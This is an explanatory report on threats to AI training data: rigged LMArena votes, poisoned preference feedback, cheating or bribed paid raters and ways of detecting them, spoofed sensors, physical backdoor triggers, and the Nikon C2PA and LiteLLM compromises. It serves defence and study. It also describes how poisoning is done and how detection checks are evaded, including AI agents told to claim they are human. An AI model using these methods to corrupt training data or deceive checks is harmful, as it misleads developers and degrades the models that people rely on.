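Someone with access to the stored votes could change the rankings more easily. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a well-chosen 0.003 per cent of votes can change which models are at the top.

LMArena already had bot detection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for suspicious voters when the researchers contacted it in August 2024. By January 2025, it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. It said then that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

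The joint study with LMArena's developers measures a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's costs:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + classifier

Without any defences, the attack costs about $440, almost all of it for the classifier. If the site accepted each prompt only once, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for every comparison, at about $2.20 each. Moving from 5th to 1st place would then cost roughly $450,000. An attacker could avoid most of this cost with a classifier like Min and colleagues', which also recognised models from their answers to prompts it had not seen in training. On the real site, it identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers from three models.

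Checking for unusual voting patterns is also less effective against an attacker who adapts. Min and colleagues' attacker cast about a fifth of their votes as an ordinary user would, which lowered the detection rate to 20 per cent and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15 per cent. LMArena could publish a slightly wrong ranking and look for voters who follow it, but this would give readers a less accurate leaderboard. Discarding votes that contradict the models' past records cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting Min and colleagues tried, but it also discards honest votes for a weaker model that gave the better answer.

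### From leaderboard votes to training data

A vote on Chatbot Arena records the same information as a preference label. LMArena publishes a fraction of the votes it collects, and other developers can train on them. If someone rigs votes to improve a model's rank and LMArena publishes those votes, they become false preference labels in the training set of any developer who uses them. The person who cast them may not have intended this, in which case the rigging is tampering but not poisoning.

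*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 per cent of the Arena data. It also reports tests of models fine-tuned on different mixtures of Arena and other data. A moderate amount of Arena data improved scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, by an estimated 112 per cent in relative terms, with little benefit on other tasks. Developers who care about their rank therefore have a reason to train on this data. The experiment doesn't separate the value of the votes from that of the prompts and answers. Neither of the two vote-rigging studies trained a model on rigged votes.

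Votes can also influence a model without entering its training data. LMArena lets companies test unreleased models under code names and tells visitors that their feedback can influence "which models move forward". A group of voters could try to get a company to release the version they prefer.

### Defences and what they cost

A limit on ratings per account would barely slow the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. At ten ratings a day, one account could submit 200 ratings in 20 days, and 20 accounts could do it in one day. Rate limits are more useful on Chatbot Arena, where an attacker has to request tens of thousands of comparisons. The joint study suggests, for example, limiting each user to the median user's activity, but this would also restrict the more active half of honest users.

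A developer can instead give more weight to accounts with a good record. New users would then have little influence, and a patient attacker could still earn a good record with honest ratings, like the colluders who do careful work on everything except Brand K. Requiring a login makes each extra account harder to get, but it also ends anonymity, and people may ask different questions when they have to identify themselves.

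In the *LLM Hypnosis* attack, the false claim first appears in the attacker's own prompt, a weakness that defences based on limits and reputations don't exploit. A developer could ignore ratings of any answer that repeats what the user supplied. Hillel and colleagues did not test this. It would probably stop their attack in its present form, but it would also remove ratings of translations, summaries and edited texts, which have to reuse what the user supplied. Genuine corrections would be lost too, because a customer who tells the assistant that her kettle has no exposed heating element, and then gives the improved answer a thumbs-up, leaves the same kind of record as an attacker.

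Li and colleagues' sorting method keeps more of the feedback. The model itself determines whether a correction applies to every good answer, so it could reject a false claim about a subject well covered in its training data, but it has less information for checking a claim about an invented animal.

The safest choice for ratings is to discard them all, though this leaves Chen and colleagues' attack possible if the developer still trains on users' prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what written feedback is worth. They inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult questions and asked two models to improve the answers, with and without feedback pointing to the error. They repeated the test with real complaints from recorded conversations:

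| Model | Inserted errors fixed without feedback | With feedback | Real complaints resolved without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge cannot fully replace user feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real complaints that a model had resolved only with feedback, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the answers written with and without it. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 34 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54 per cent of Qwen3 8B's. A developer who relies on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback is worthless.

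The figures for real complaints are uncertain because the model that judged whether a complaint was resolved agreed with human checkers only slightly more often than chance. The models that revised the answers read the feedback but did not train on it, so the gains show how much information written feedback contains, which is probably more than a thumbs-down contains.

Training on user reactions can go wrong even when all the users are honest. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small models every night on the day's tasks that simulated users seemed happy with. Some users politely thanked the model for failed attempts at online shopping. One filter counted this as approval, and three of five models collapsed after training on the failures. A stricter filter that accepted only clear verdicts kept four of five models close to the best achievable result for two weeks,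 but it let through so few examples that by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. In a customer service test where users could not see whether the model had done what they asked, 80 per cent of the examples that passed the filter were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

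## Surveys and field studies of paid raters

Developers expect more of paid raters than of ordinary users because someone, usually at another company, has vetted the raters, checks their work and can refuse to pay for it.

### How developers buy ratings

AFP reported that large technology companies contract rating work out to many suppliers. According to SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, some raters are employees of outsourcing firms. Others find work on crowdwork platforms, which offer tasks to a large pool of independent contractors. These contractors earn a fee for each task only if the client accepts the result. This gives them a reason to work fast and to choose the answer they expect a reviewer to accept, even if they prefer a different one.

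SOMO's map of the industry, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive*, lists 18 suppliers for Amazon alone, including Scale AI, Appen and Toloka. One person could therefore rate for the same developer through several suppliers, each of which would see only one account. The worker pools are also large. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, and its competitor Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to a Verge article excerpted by beSpacific.

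Scale AI recruits many of its raters through a subsidiary called Outlier. The Tynan Files, a newsletter, reports that its writer applied there and had to supply a CV, university grades and a LinkedIn profile, agree to a background check and a video interview, and pass an exam. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation, describes a largely automated sign-up in which the applicant confirms a phone number, uploads identity and tax documents, and links a payment account. Requirements may vary between jobs, but nearly all of these checks happen before the first task.

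### Accounts that change hands

Outlier's pay depends on the rater's country, so an account registered in Spain can earn more than one registered in Kenya. AlgorithmWatch investigated the resulting trade in accounts. Its reporters posed as a man with a Spanish phone number and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. A member with a Kenyan number offered to open an Outlier account in that man's name and use it himself. He used a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through somebody's home connection, to appear to be in Spain. He claimed to prepare ten such accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo ID.

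They also tried to buy a finished account. The seller took $70 and then another $30 for a supposed extra, demanded $50 more, and never delivered the account. When they advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40 per cent of its earnings, six people from Kenya discussed the work with them. One said that the owner of a Canadian account was paying him half. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

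The reporters took part in these negotiations, so the offers are well documented, but the numbers come from sellers, at least one of whom was a swindler. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but did not answer directly when asked whether the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts. About 40 of the groups were later taken down.

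Someone who rents an account may still label carefully and accurately, but the developer then has a false record of who made the labels, which matters if they wanted a native speaker or a chemist. Sybil accounts, which one party controls and presents as independent people, do more harm. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some annotators kept several accounts to protect their income in case they lost one for breaking the rules. Even with that motive, the developer would count one person's opinion several times.

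The business magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to AllMind's summary of them, *Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, unqualified contractors submitted gibberish and AI-generated text on a large scale. The summary doesn't establish how much of this text reached a training set.

A descaler maker that wanted favourable labels could rent accounts in the same market, or pay raters who already have accounts. None of these investigations describes either happening. The sellers and renters AlgorithmWatch met wanted a share of the wages, and nobody asked for particular answers.

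### What 155 researchers noticed

Raters can also hand their work to a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey that asked researchers how often they had noticed this. The team ran the survey from August 2025 to March 2026 and advertised it through social media, mailing lists, personal contacts, and emails to researchers who had recently published on crowdsourcing. Of 401 people who opened the survey, 162 finished it, and 155 responses remained after exclusions. Most respondents worked in engineering sciences, a category that includes language processing.

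The much-quoted result is that 44 per cent had seen language-model use in their data. It refers to the 100 respondents who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, of whom 44 had noticed it. They relied on these signs, and could name several:

| Sign | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| A writing style typical of AI | 63.6% |
| Unusually fast completion | 63.6% |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43.2% |
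| Very similar answers from different workers | 31.8% |
| Formatting marks left in the text | 31.8% |
| The worker volunteered that they had used AI | 20.5% |
| An automated detection tool | 11.4% |

This is a count of researchers, so it gives little indication of how many responses were contaminated. Somebody who found one suspicious answer among 5,000 counts the same as somebody who found 2,000. Most of the signs require judgment, so some of the 44 may have suspected honest writers, and some of the other 56 may have missed real cases. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported language-model use more often, at 60 per cent. Velutharambath and colleagues also warn that people who worry about the problem were more likely to respond.

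Of the 44 survey respondents who found suspect answers in their data, 25 removed them, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nearly all had expected the problem, and three quarters of those who expected it had taken precautions, most often by warning workers. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI for parts of the survey itself.

### From workers to submissions

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants, said they used them to answer open questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) described a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open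 question. Some may have done so for reasons other than using a language model, such as translating the text.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. A language model compared the chats with the tasks and counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT's output had contributed materially to an answer, whether or not the study allowed AI use.

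More than two thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1 per cent of all submissions were assisted. Most workers can therefore have used it at some point even though little of the data is affected. The earlier estimates were also higher partly because they covered writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort.

Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions, or more than 200 each. One such worker in a developer's pool could cause a serious problem in a small dataset. Workers had little financial reason to avoid assistance, because researchers approved 99.6 per cent of assisted submissions, compared with 99.7 per cent of the others. Researchers also approved all 60 submissions where the instructions had clearly banned AI and a decision was recorded.

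About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's AI detector for open questions does not cover. Preference labels have this format. Sehgal and colleagues could not see activity on other chatbots, which three quarters of the workers also used more than once a month. They also could not confirm that workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote, and their sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. The 1 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high for Prolific, and it may not apply to suppliers such as Outlier.

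### Automated respondents

A worker who consults a chatbot still reads the task, whereas an AI agent can fill in the whole form alone. Researchers traditionally used attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to screen out inattentive people and simple bots. In 2025, Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks, according to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026).

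This shows that such agents can work, but not that many people use them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for them on seven platforms. They first tried 12 tests on people they met in person and on AI agents, and kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five:

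| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics Panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk, via CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

A person who pastes in an answer or looks one up can also fail, so these percentages do not measure the share of participants who were AI agents. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person.

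*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) found fewer AI agents. Among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, its main test detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of cases on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 per cent elsewhere. The detected agents resembled scripted bots more than language models. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than the presence of agents. Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific has not released its detection tool. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used different tests and also found that Prolific had one of the lowest rates and Mechanical Turk by far the highest, so the ranking of these two does not depend on Prolific's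 tool.

Cost has probably limited how many surveys AI agents complete. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through the same survey 40 times each. Three used free software on the researchers' computer and cost nothing beyond electricity, while the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably detected them all. Written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did, which is a reason to ask raters to explain their choice in a sentence.

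Asking participants directly whether they use AI takes even less effort. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) calls a question about AI use "surprisingly effective" and reports that some agents refuse to take surveys at all. But when Rilla and colleagues instructed the nine agents they tested to identify as human, as a dishonest operator would, only one regularly admitted to being AI.

In Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' study, one agent escaped detection completely. Its designer knew the five tests in advance and could practise on them, but did not try to beat one of them. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, which paid $1, and took almost three times as long as a person. Running it for the fee would lose money, but a saboteur might still use it because they would profit from the changed model.

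### A rater who lies only about descaler

Cheating for pay is thus common enough that developers should plan for it. Sabotage is much harder to observe, and none of these studies looked for it. A rater bribed by Brand K can hide by doing careful work on everything else, as the patient colluders did in the earlier example.

Suppose she labels 1,000 comparisons, of which ten concern descaler. The developer has mixed in 50 gold questions (tasks with a known answer), chosen at random from the same subjects. There is a 60 per cent chance that none of them concerns descaler. If one does and she gets it wrong, she still scores 98 per cent on the gold questions. Gold questions also need clear answers, so they cannot include close comparisons, where her lie would be hardest to notice.

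Overlapping assignments give the same comparison to several raters so that the developer can measure how often they agree. At the 70 to 30 split used earlier, two honest raters agree 58 per cent of the time, while a rater who always takes the minority side agrees with an honest one 30 per cent of the time. On ten comparisons about descaler, she would have about three matches instead of six. If all her comparisons are equally divisive, an honest rater would have about 580 matches in 1,000, and chance alone typically moves this number by about 16, so a loss of three is too small to notice in the total. A developer who looked only at the descaler comparisons would have a better chance of detecting the bribed rater, unless the other raters had taken the same bribe.

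Timing checks catch raters who answer without reading, so they would miss a rater who reads everything. They are also unreliable for detecting ordinary cheating. Many researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues treated fast completion as a sign of AI use, but Sehgal and colleagues found that AI-assisted submissions tended to take longer.

Identity verification makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent this. But a document check at enrolment cannot establish who will do the work later, and a bribed rater can pass it using her real identity.

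### Peer prediction

These checks either require known answers or reward agreement. Raters who all copy one language model agree with each other perfectly. Peer prediction is a family of methods that score a rater by how much her answers reveal about other raters' answers, without any known answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapted it to detect copying. For questions with two options, their method works as follows:

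1. The developer has a language model answer the questions.
2. They pick a question that the rater and a peer both answered, and add one point if the two answers match.
3. They pick another question the peer answered, on which the model gave the same answer as before. They subtract one point if the rater's answer to the original question matches the peer's answer to this one.
4. They repeat this many times and take the average.

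In symbols, for questions on which the model gave the same answer,

score = P(match on the same question) − P(match on different questions)

The subtraction removes agreement that comes only from the model. For example, take 20 comparisons in which the model prefers A ten times and B ten times. In each group of ten, every honest rater sides with the model seven times, and two honest raters agree with each other eight times. A copier always gives the model's answer. The table compares the method with a version that ignores the model and picks the other question from all 20:

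| Rater and peer | Match on the same question | Match on different questions, ignoring the model | Score | Match on different questions, same model answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and honest | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Copier and honest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Copier and copier | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the developer scores raters without accounting for the model's answers, two raters who both copy the model get the highest score. Once the scoring includes those answers, only honest raters score above zero, because their answers share something that doesn't come from the model. Real models vary their answers between attempts, so real copiers do not score exactly zero.

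Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons from Prolific, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 per cent of the pool. They measured success with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest rater scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which is 0.5 for guessing:

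| Method | Average AUC | AUC at the worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other raters | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Agreement on answers that differ from the model's | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Peer prediction without the model | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction with the model | 0.85 | 0.77 |

An AUC of 0.85 still means that a cheater outscores an honest rater in about 15 of 100 random pairs, so dismissing everyone with a low score would punish some honest raters. On three tasks about offensive comments, the new method beat the best alternative by only 0.01 to 0.02. Dawid and Skene's method often did better when no cheater used a language model. Every original rater was also counted as honest in the tests, though some may have cheated.

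The method works only if, after allowing for the model's answers, honest raters have more in common with each other than copiers have with honest raters or with other copiers. The developer cannot fully check this condition. It generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers, but could fail when the developer used a different one. The developer would therefore have to guess which models raters use, or repeat the test with several. The study used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models. Copying from a newer model whose answers are closer to people's would be harder for the score to detect.

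The guarantee also covers only what Zhang, Pang and colleagues call naive cheating, in which a rater answers some questions honestly and the rest with noise or copied answers that don't depend on her own judgment. They prove that raters who blend their honest judgments with a model's answers can sometimes score higher than honest raters, and suggest that catching such deliberate strategies may require checking many answers against known ones. Brand K's rater forms an honest judgment and then decides whether to report it, so the guarantee does not cover her. Ten lies in 1,000 labels would lower her score by one or two per cent, far less than the normal variation between honest raters. To catch her, the developer would need trusted answers about descaler and a reason to check that subject.

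## Case reports of compromised recording devices and collection software

Unlike a bribed rater, someone who films her own kitchen can send in false data without knowing it if another person has given her camera false input, altered the camera, or broken into the software that handles its files. Published cases contain much more detail about how companies found and replaced the compromised part than about what happened to the data.

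### Deceiving a sensor and altering a device

An attacker can corrupt a recording without touching the device, because many sensors respond to physical effects their designers did not intend them to measure. *Light Commands* (Sugawara et al., 2020) showed that the microphones in smart speakers and phones register a laser as sound when its brightness varies in the pattern of a spoken command. Voice assistants carried out commands sent this way from up to 110 metres away. *WALNUT* (Trippel et al., 2017) used sound to tamper with accelerometers, the chips that measure movement in phones and fitness trackers. Of the 20 models tested, sound could skew the readings of 75 per cent and control the readings of 65 per cent. Sound from a $5 speaker made a Fitbit count steps that nobody had taken.

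Neither team trained a model on the false readings. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) came closer to corrupting a training channel in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They collected 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, using seven everyday objects such as sunglasses as triggers, and trained face recognition models on data in which people wearing a chosen object were labeled with the wrong name. Objects on the face worked well as triggers, but earrings did not, because the models relied mainly on features in the middle of the face. The cameras accurately recorded objects that people were really wearing, and only the names were false.

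Altering a recording device's firmware gives an attacker more control than aiming a laser or loudspeaker at the device. Firmware is the built-in software that operates the sensor and writes the file, so whoever changes it can edit, replace or delete a recording before it leaves the device. For example, altered firmware might remove every video in which a Brand K kettle boils over, which a laser cannot do. An attacker with a laser or loudspeaker also has to be near each device, while altered firmware can reach every unit that installs the same update and stay there until somebody replaces it.

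An inspector who opens a device after an attack from outside will find nothing wrong with it, but a second sensor of a different kind may contradict the false reading, within the limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved. Altered firmware can produce recordings that look flawless, so an inspector has to examine the firmware itself to detect the tampering.

### How a camera signs a picture

A photo file normally includes the time, place and camera model, but anyone can edit these details. Device signing makes such edits detectable. Canon, Nikon and Sony use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. In outline, signing works as follows:

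1. The camera holds a private key, a secret number, preferably in a chip that can use the key but never releases it. A matching public key can check signatures but cannot make them.
2. An authority issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to this camera. Owners of a Nikon Z6 III apply for one through an online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and load it into the camera.
3. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a hash of the image and its details. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, these can include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. The camera signs the result with its private key and stores the signature in the file.
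4. A checking program recomputes the hash and tests the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed the signed data in the meantime, the test fails.
5. The program confirms that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and asks whether that authority has revoked it.

Editing software that follows the standard can add its own signed records of changes to a photo, such as cropping or adjusting the contrast. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* points out that the chain of records breaks if somebody deletes them or edits the file in other software. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of tampering, because many ordinary programs could have removed it.

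A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular key to sign this exact file. If the key has never left the camera, it also identifies the camera. It cannot prove that the scene was real, because a recorder that signs its files would also sign words that a laser had fed into its microphone. Canon (2026) warns that the capture time may be wrong because it comes from the camera's internal clock, so Canon's system for news organisations adds timestamps from outside authorities. These prove that the file existed by a certain moment, but the photographer could have taken the picture long before.

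People disagree about how much it matters that a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. The heise online column *Photo news* argues that signing such photographs does not defeat the system, because readers also learn who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the US president by a stranger in a remote village would convince nobody, while one by an agency photographer outside the White House would be believed. This argument is reasonable for a newsroom that knows its photographers, but less helpful to a developer who buys video from thousands of strangers. According to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*, Sony's Camera Verify service addresses the screen problem by checking whether the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject. A scene staged in a real kitchen would still pass that check.

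Attestation lets a developer check whether an attacker has altered a device's firmware. When the device starts, a protected component computes a hash of the firmware and signs the hash, and the developer compares it with the hash of the manufacturer's release. This would not have helped with the Nikon Z6 III, because the fault was in the manufacturer's own release.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released firmware version 2.00 for the Z6 III, making the camera its first with the Nikon Authenticity Service. Nikon said the service would let users prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera.

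Within about a week, Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6 III cameras, found a way to make one sign a picture taken with the other. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how he loaded a certificate into only one camera, used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", and moved the memory card to the camera with the certificate. That camera's multiple exposure mode can combine a stored picture with a new one. Horshack took the new one with the lens cap on, so it was black and added nothing visible. The camera signed the combined image as its own photograph, and a public online checker accepted it.

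Horshack got the camera to put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken, without extracting the key or breaking the cryptography. Nikon had foreseen a related problem. Its announcement states that the camera does not add provenance information to pictures edited in the camera, but Nikon apparently treated a multiple exposure as a new photograph rather than an edit.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. In the following weeks, Horshack made a more striking forgery by having an AI model generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, converting it into Nikon's raw file format, and getting his camera to sign it. No camera had photographed the image, not even from a screen. In his account, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*,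 Horshack attributed the picture's two-tone appearance to his unfinished colour conversion.

Nikon then emailed everyone who had registered for the service to say that it would stop issuing certificates and invalidate all those it had issued since the launch. Even genuine photos signed with those certificates would no longer count as proof of provenance. Nikon had little choice, because the signatures on doctored photos did not differ from those on ordinary ones.

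The revocation did not take effect everywhere. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that a camera lost its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud, so a camera kept offline could go on signing. Nikon switched off its own online checker, but other checkers still accepted the forged pictures. C2PA's software can check for revocation, but the checking tools did not do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his forgeries failed it. He asked the maintainers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to turn it on by default.

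Even a checker that looks for revocation can accept forged pictures. Certificate authorities use a protocol called OCSP to report whether a certificate has been revoked, and a signed file can include a response obtained earlier. According to a comment in the source code of a checker published by Google, a single "good" response is enough under the C2PA specification to treat a credential as not revoked. This rule makes sense when a key is stolen, because pictures signed before the theft are still genuine. In the Nikon case, however, the flaw existed from the first signature, so a "good" response from August 2025 could allow a forged picture to pass even after Nikon had revoked the certificate.

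The heise columnist thought few forged pictures were likely to be in circulation, because hardly anyone used the system yet. None of the accounts of the case links a forged picture to a training set. But a developer who had used Nikon's signatures to select genuine photos would have had to recheck every photo.

Nikon promised to announce the service's return on its Imaging Cloud website, but it is unclear whether the service has returned. In January 2026, the download page, Nikon's *Z6III Firmware*, still offered version 2.00. In March, Nikon's Australian website described how to apply for a certificate and did not mention the suspension. DOCMA's article on Canon's launch in May described Nikon as still working on such functions. Version 2.01 has since appeared, and What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists its changes, down to two renamed menu items, but does not mention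 C2PA. Manufacturers sometimes fix security flaws without announcing it, so the list does not show whether the flaw has been fixed.

### The LiteLLM packages

Recordings and labels also pass through software that neither the supplier nor the developer wrote. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

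According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromise probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically on their own code. A note from Google in OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same cause and adds that the altered versions of LiteLLM sent secrets, such as passwords and access keys, to the attackers. TechInformed reports that the attackers published the altered versions after taking over a maintainer's account. Companies that installed them had no obvious reason for suspicion, because the software came from the usual place under the usual name.

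A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. Integrity360 (2026), a security company, reports that the code in version 1.82.8 kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI company. FutureSearch investigated and was the first to report the package to PyPI. The attackers tried to obstruct the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes, in an update from that afternoon, hundreds of bots flooding the public discussion of the problem, which somebody had closed from the owner's account.

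| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI | LiteLLM |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears | Integrity360 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malicious code | Integrity360 |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch warns that 1.82.7 is compromised too | FutureSearch |
| 13:38 | PyPI blocks all downloads of LiteLLM | Integrity360 |
| 15:27 | PyPI deletes the two versions | Integrity360 |

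The sources disagree about how long people could download the altered versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while Integrity360's times add up to almost three hours. The longer period fits the rest of the timeline better, because 40 minutes from 10:39 would end at 11:19, half an hour before Integrity360 says FutureSearch noticed anything. A company that checked its installation records for only the first 40 minutes could miss an infected machine.

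SecurityWeek cites an estimate that LiteLLM is present in 36 per cent of cloud environments, and reports that thousands of systems probably downloaded the altered versions automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were not affected. The image installs preset versions of its components, so it did not download the altered ones.

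### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor, a competitor of Scale AI, was the first organisation to confirm a breach through LiteLLM, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026), so an intruder there might be able to reach data for several frontier models.

The extortion group Lapsus$ listed Mercor on its website on 30 March and offered the data for auction. Mercor confirmed an incident the next day, and its statements since then have been brief. It told The Record that its security team had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside forensic experts were helping to investigate. Its spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about the claims by Lapsus$. Most of the alarming details come from the group itself or from unconfirmed reports:

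| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack | Mercor | Confirmed by the company |
| Intruders took about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code | Lapsus$ | Not confirmed by Mercor |
| The stolen data includes Slack messages and support tickets | Lapsus$, which released a sample | Not confirmed by Mercor |
| The breach may have exposed customers' datasets and secret AI projects | Unconfirmed reports cited by Fortune | Not confirmed by Mercor |

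Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate, because it was trying to sell the data. Reports also differ on how much data it claimed to have, with The Record putting the figure at hundreds of gigabytes. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* adds that nobody had explained how Lapsus$ got the data, since researchers attribute the LiteLLM attack to another group, TeamPCP. The groups may have cooperated, or Lapsus$ may have found a different way in, which fixing LiteLLM would not have closed.

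The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that Meta halted its collaboration with Mercor. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, and it treats the exposure of training information as a fact, which Mercor has not confirmed. A customer could reasonably stop work just because it doesn't know what an intruder took, so Meta's decision is not evidence that anyone altered data.

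Nobody in these accounts, including Lapsus$, claims that anyone altered training data, but that does not rule it out. Copying a file requires read permission and altering it requires write permission, but a single stolen password may grant both. Investigators would have to establish what each stolen password allowed and whether anyone used it to change a file. SecurityWeek noted that Mercor had shared no details about the impact.

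Theft can also make later tampering easier. Pathmanathan and colleagues' most efficient attack requires a copy of the clean labels, which an attacker could get by stealing the dataset. If the stolen data included the gold questions and their answers, a bribed rater could learn which tasks to answer honestly.

### From detection to a verified replacement

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2018, divides the handling of compromised firmware into protection, detection and recovery. A protected device installs an update only after verifying its signature. Detection means comparing the firmware with a trusted reference, for instance each time the device starts, and recovery means restoring a sound copy. Each function depends on a root of trust, a small component that must be very hard to alter because the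 rest of the device relies on it. The guidelines are mainly about computers, but a camera needs the same functions. They explain how to recover the device but not what to do with the recordings it made while its firmware was compromised.

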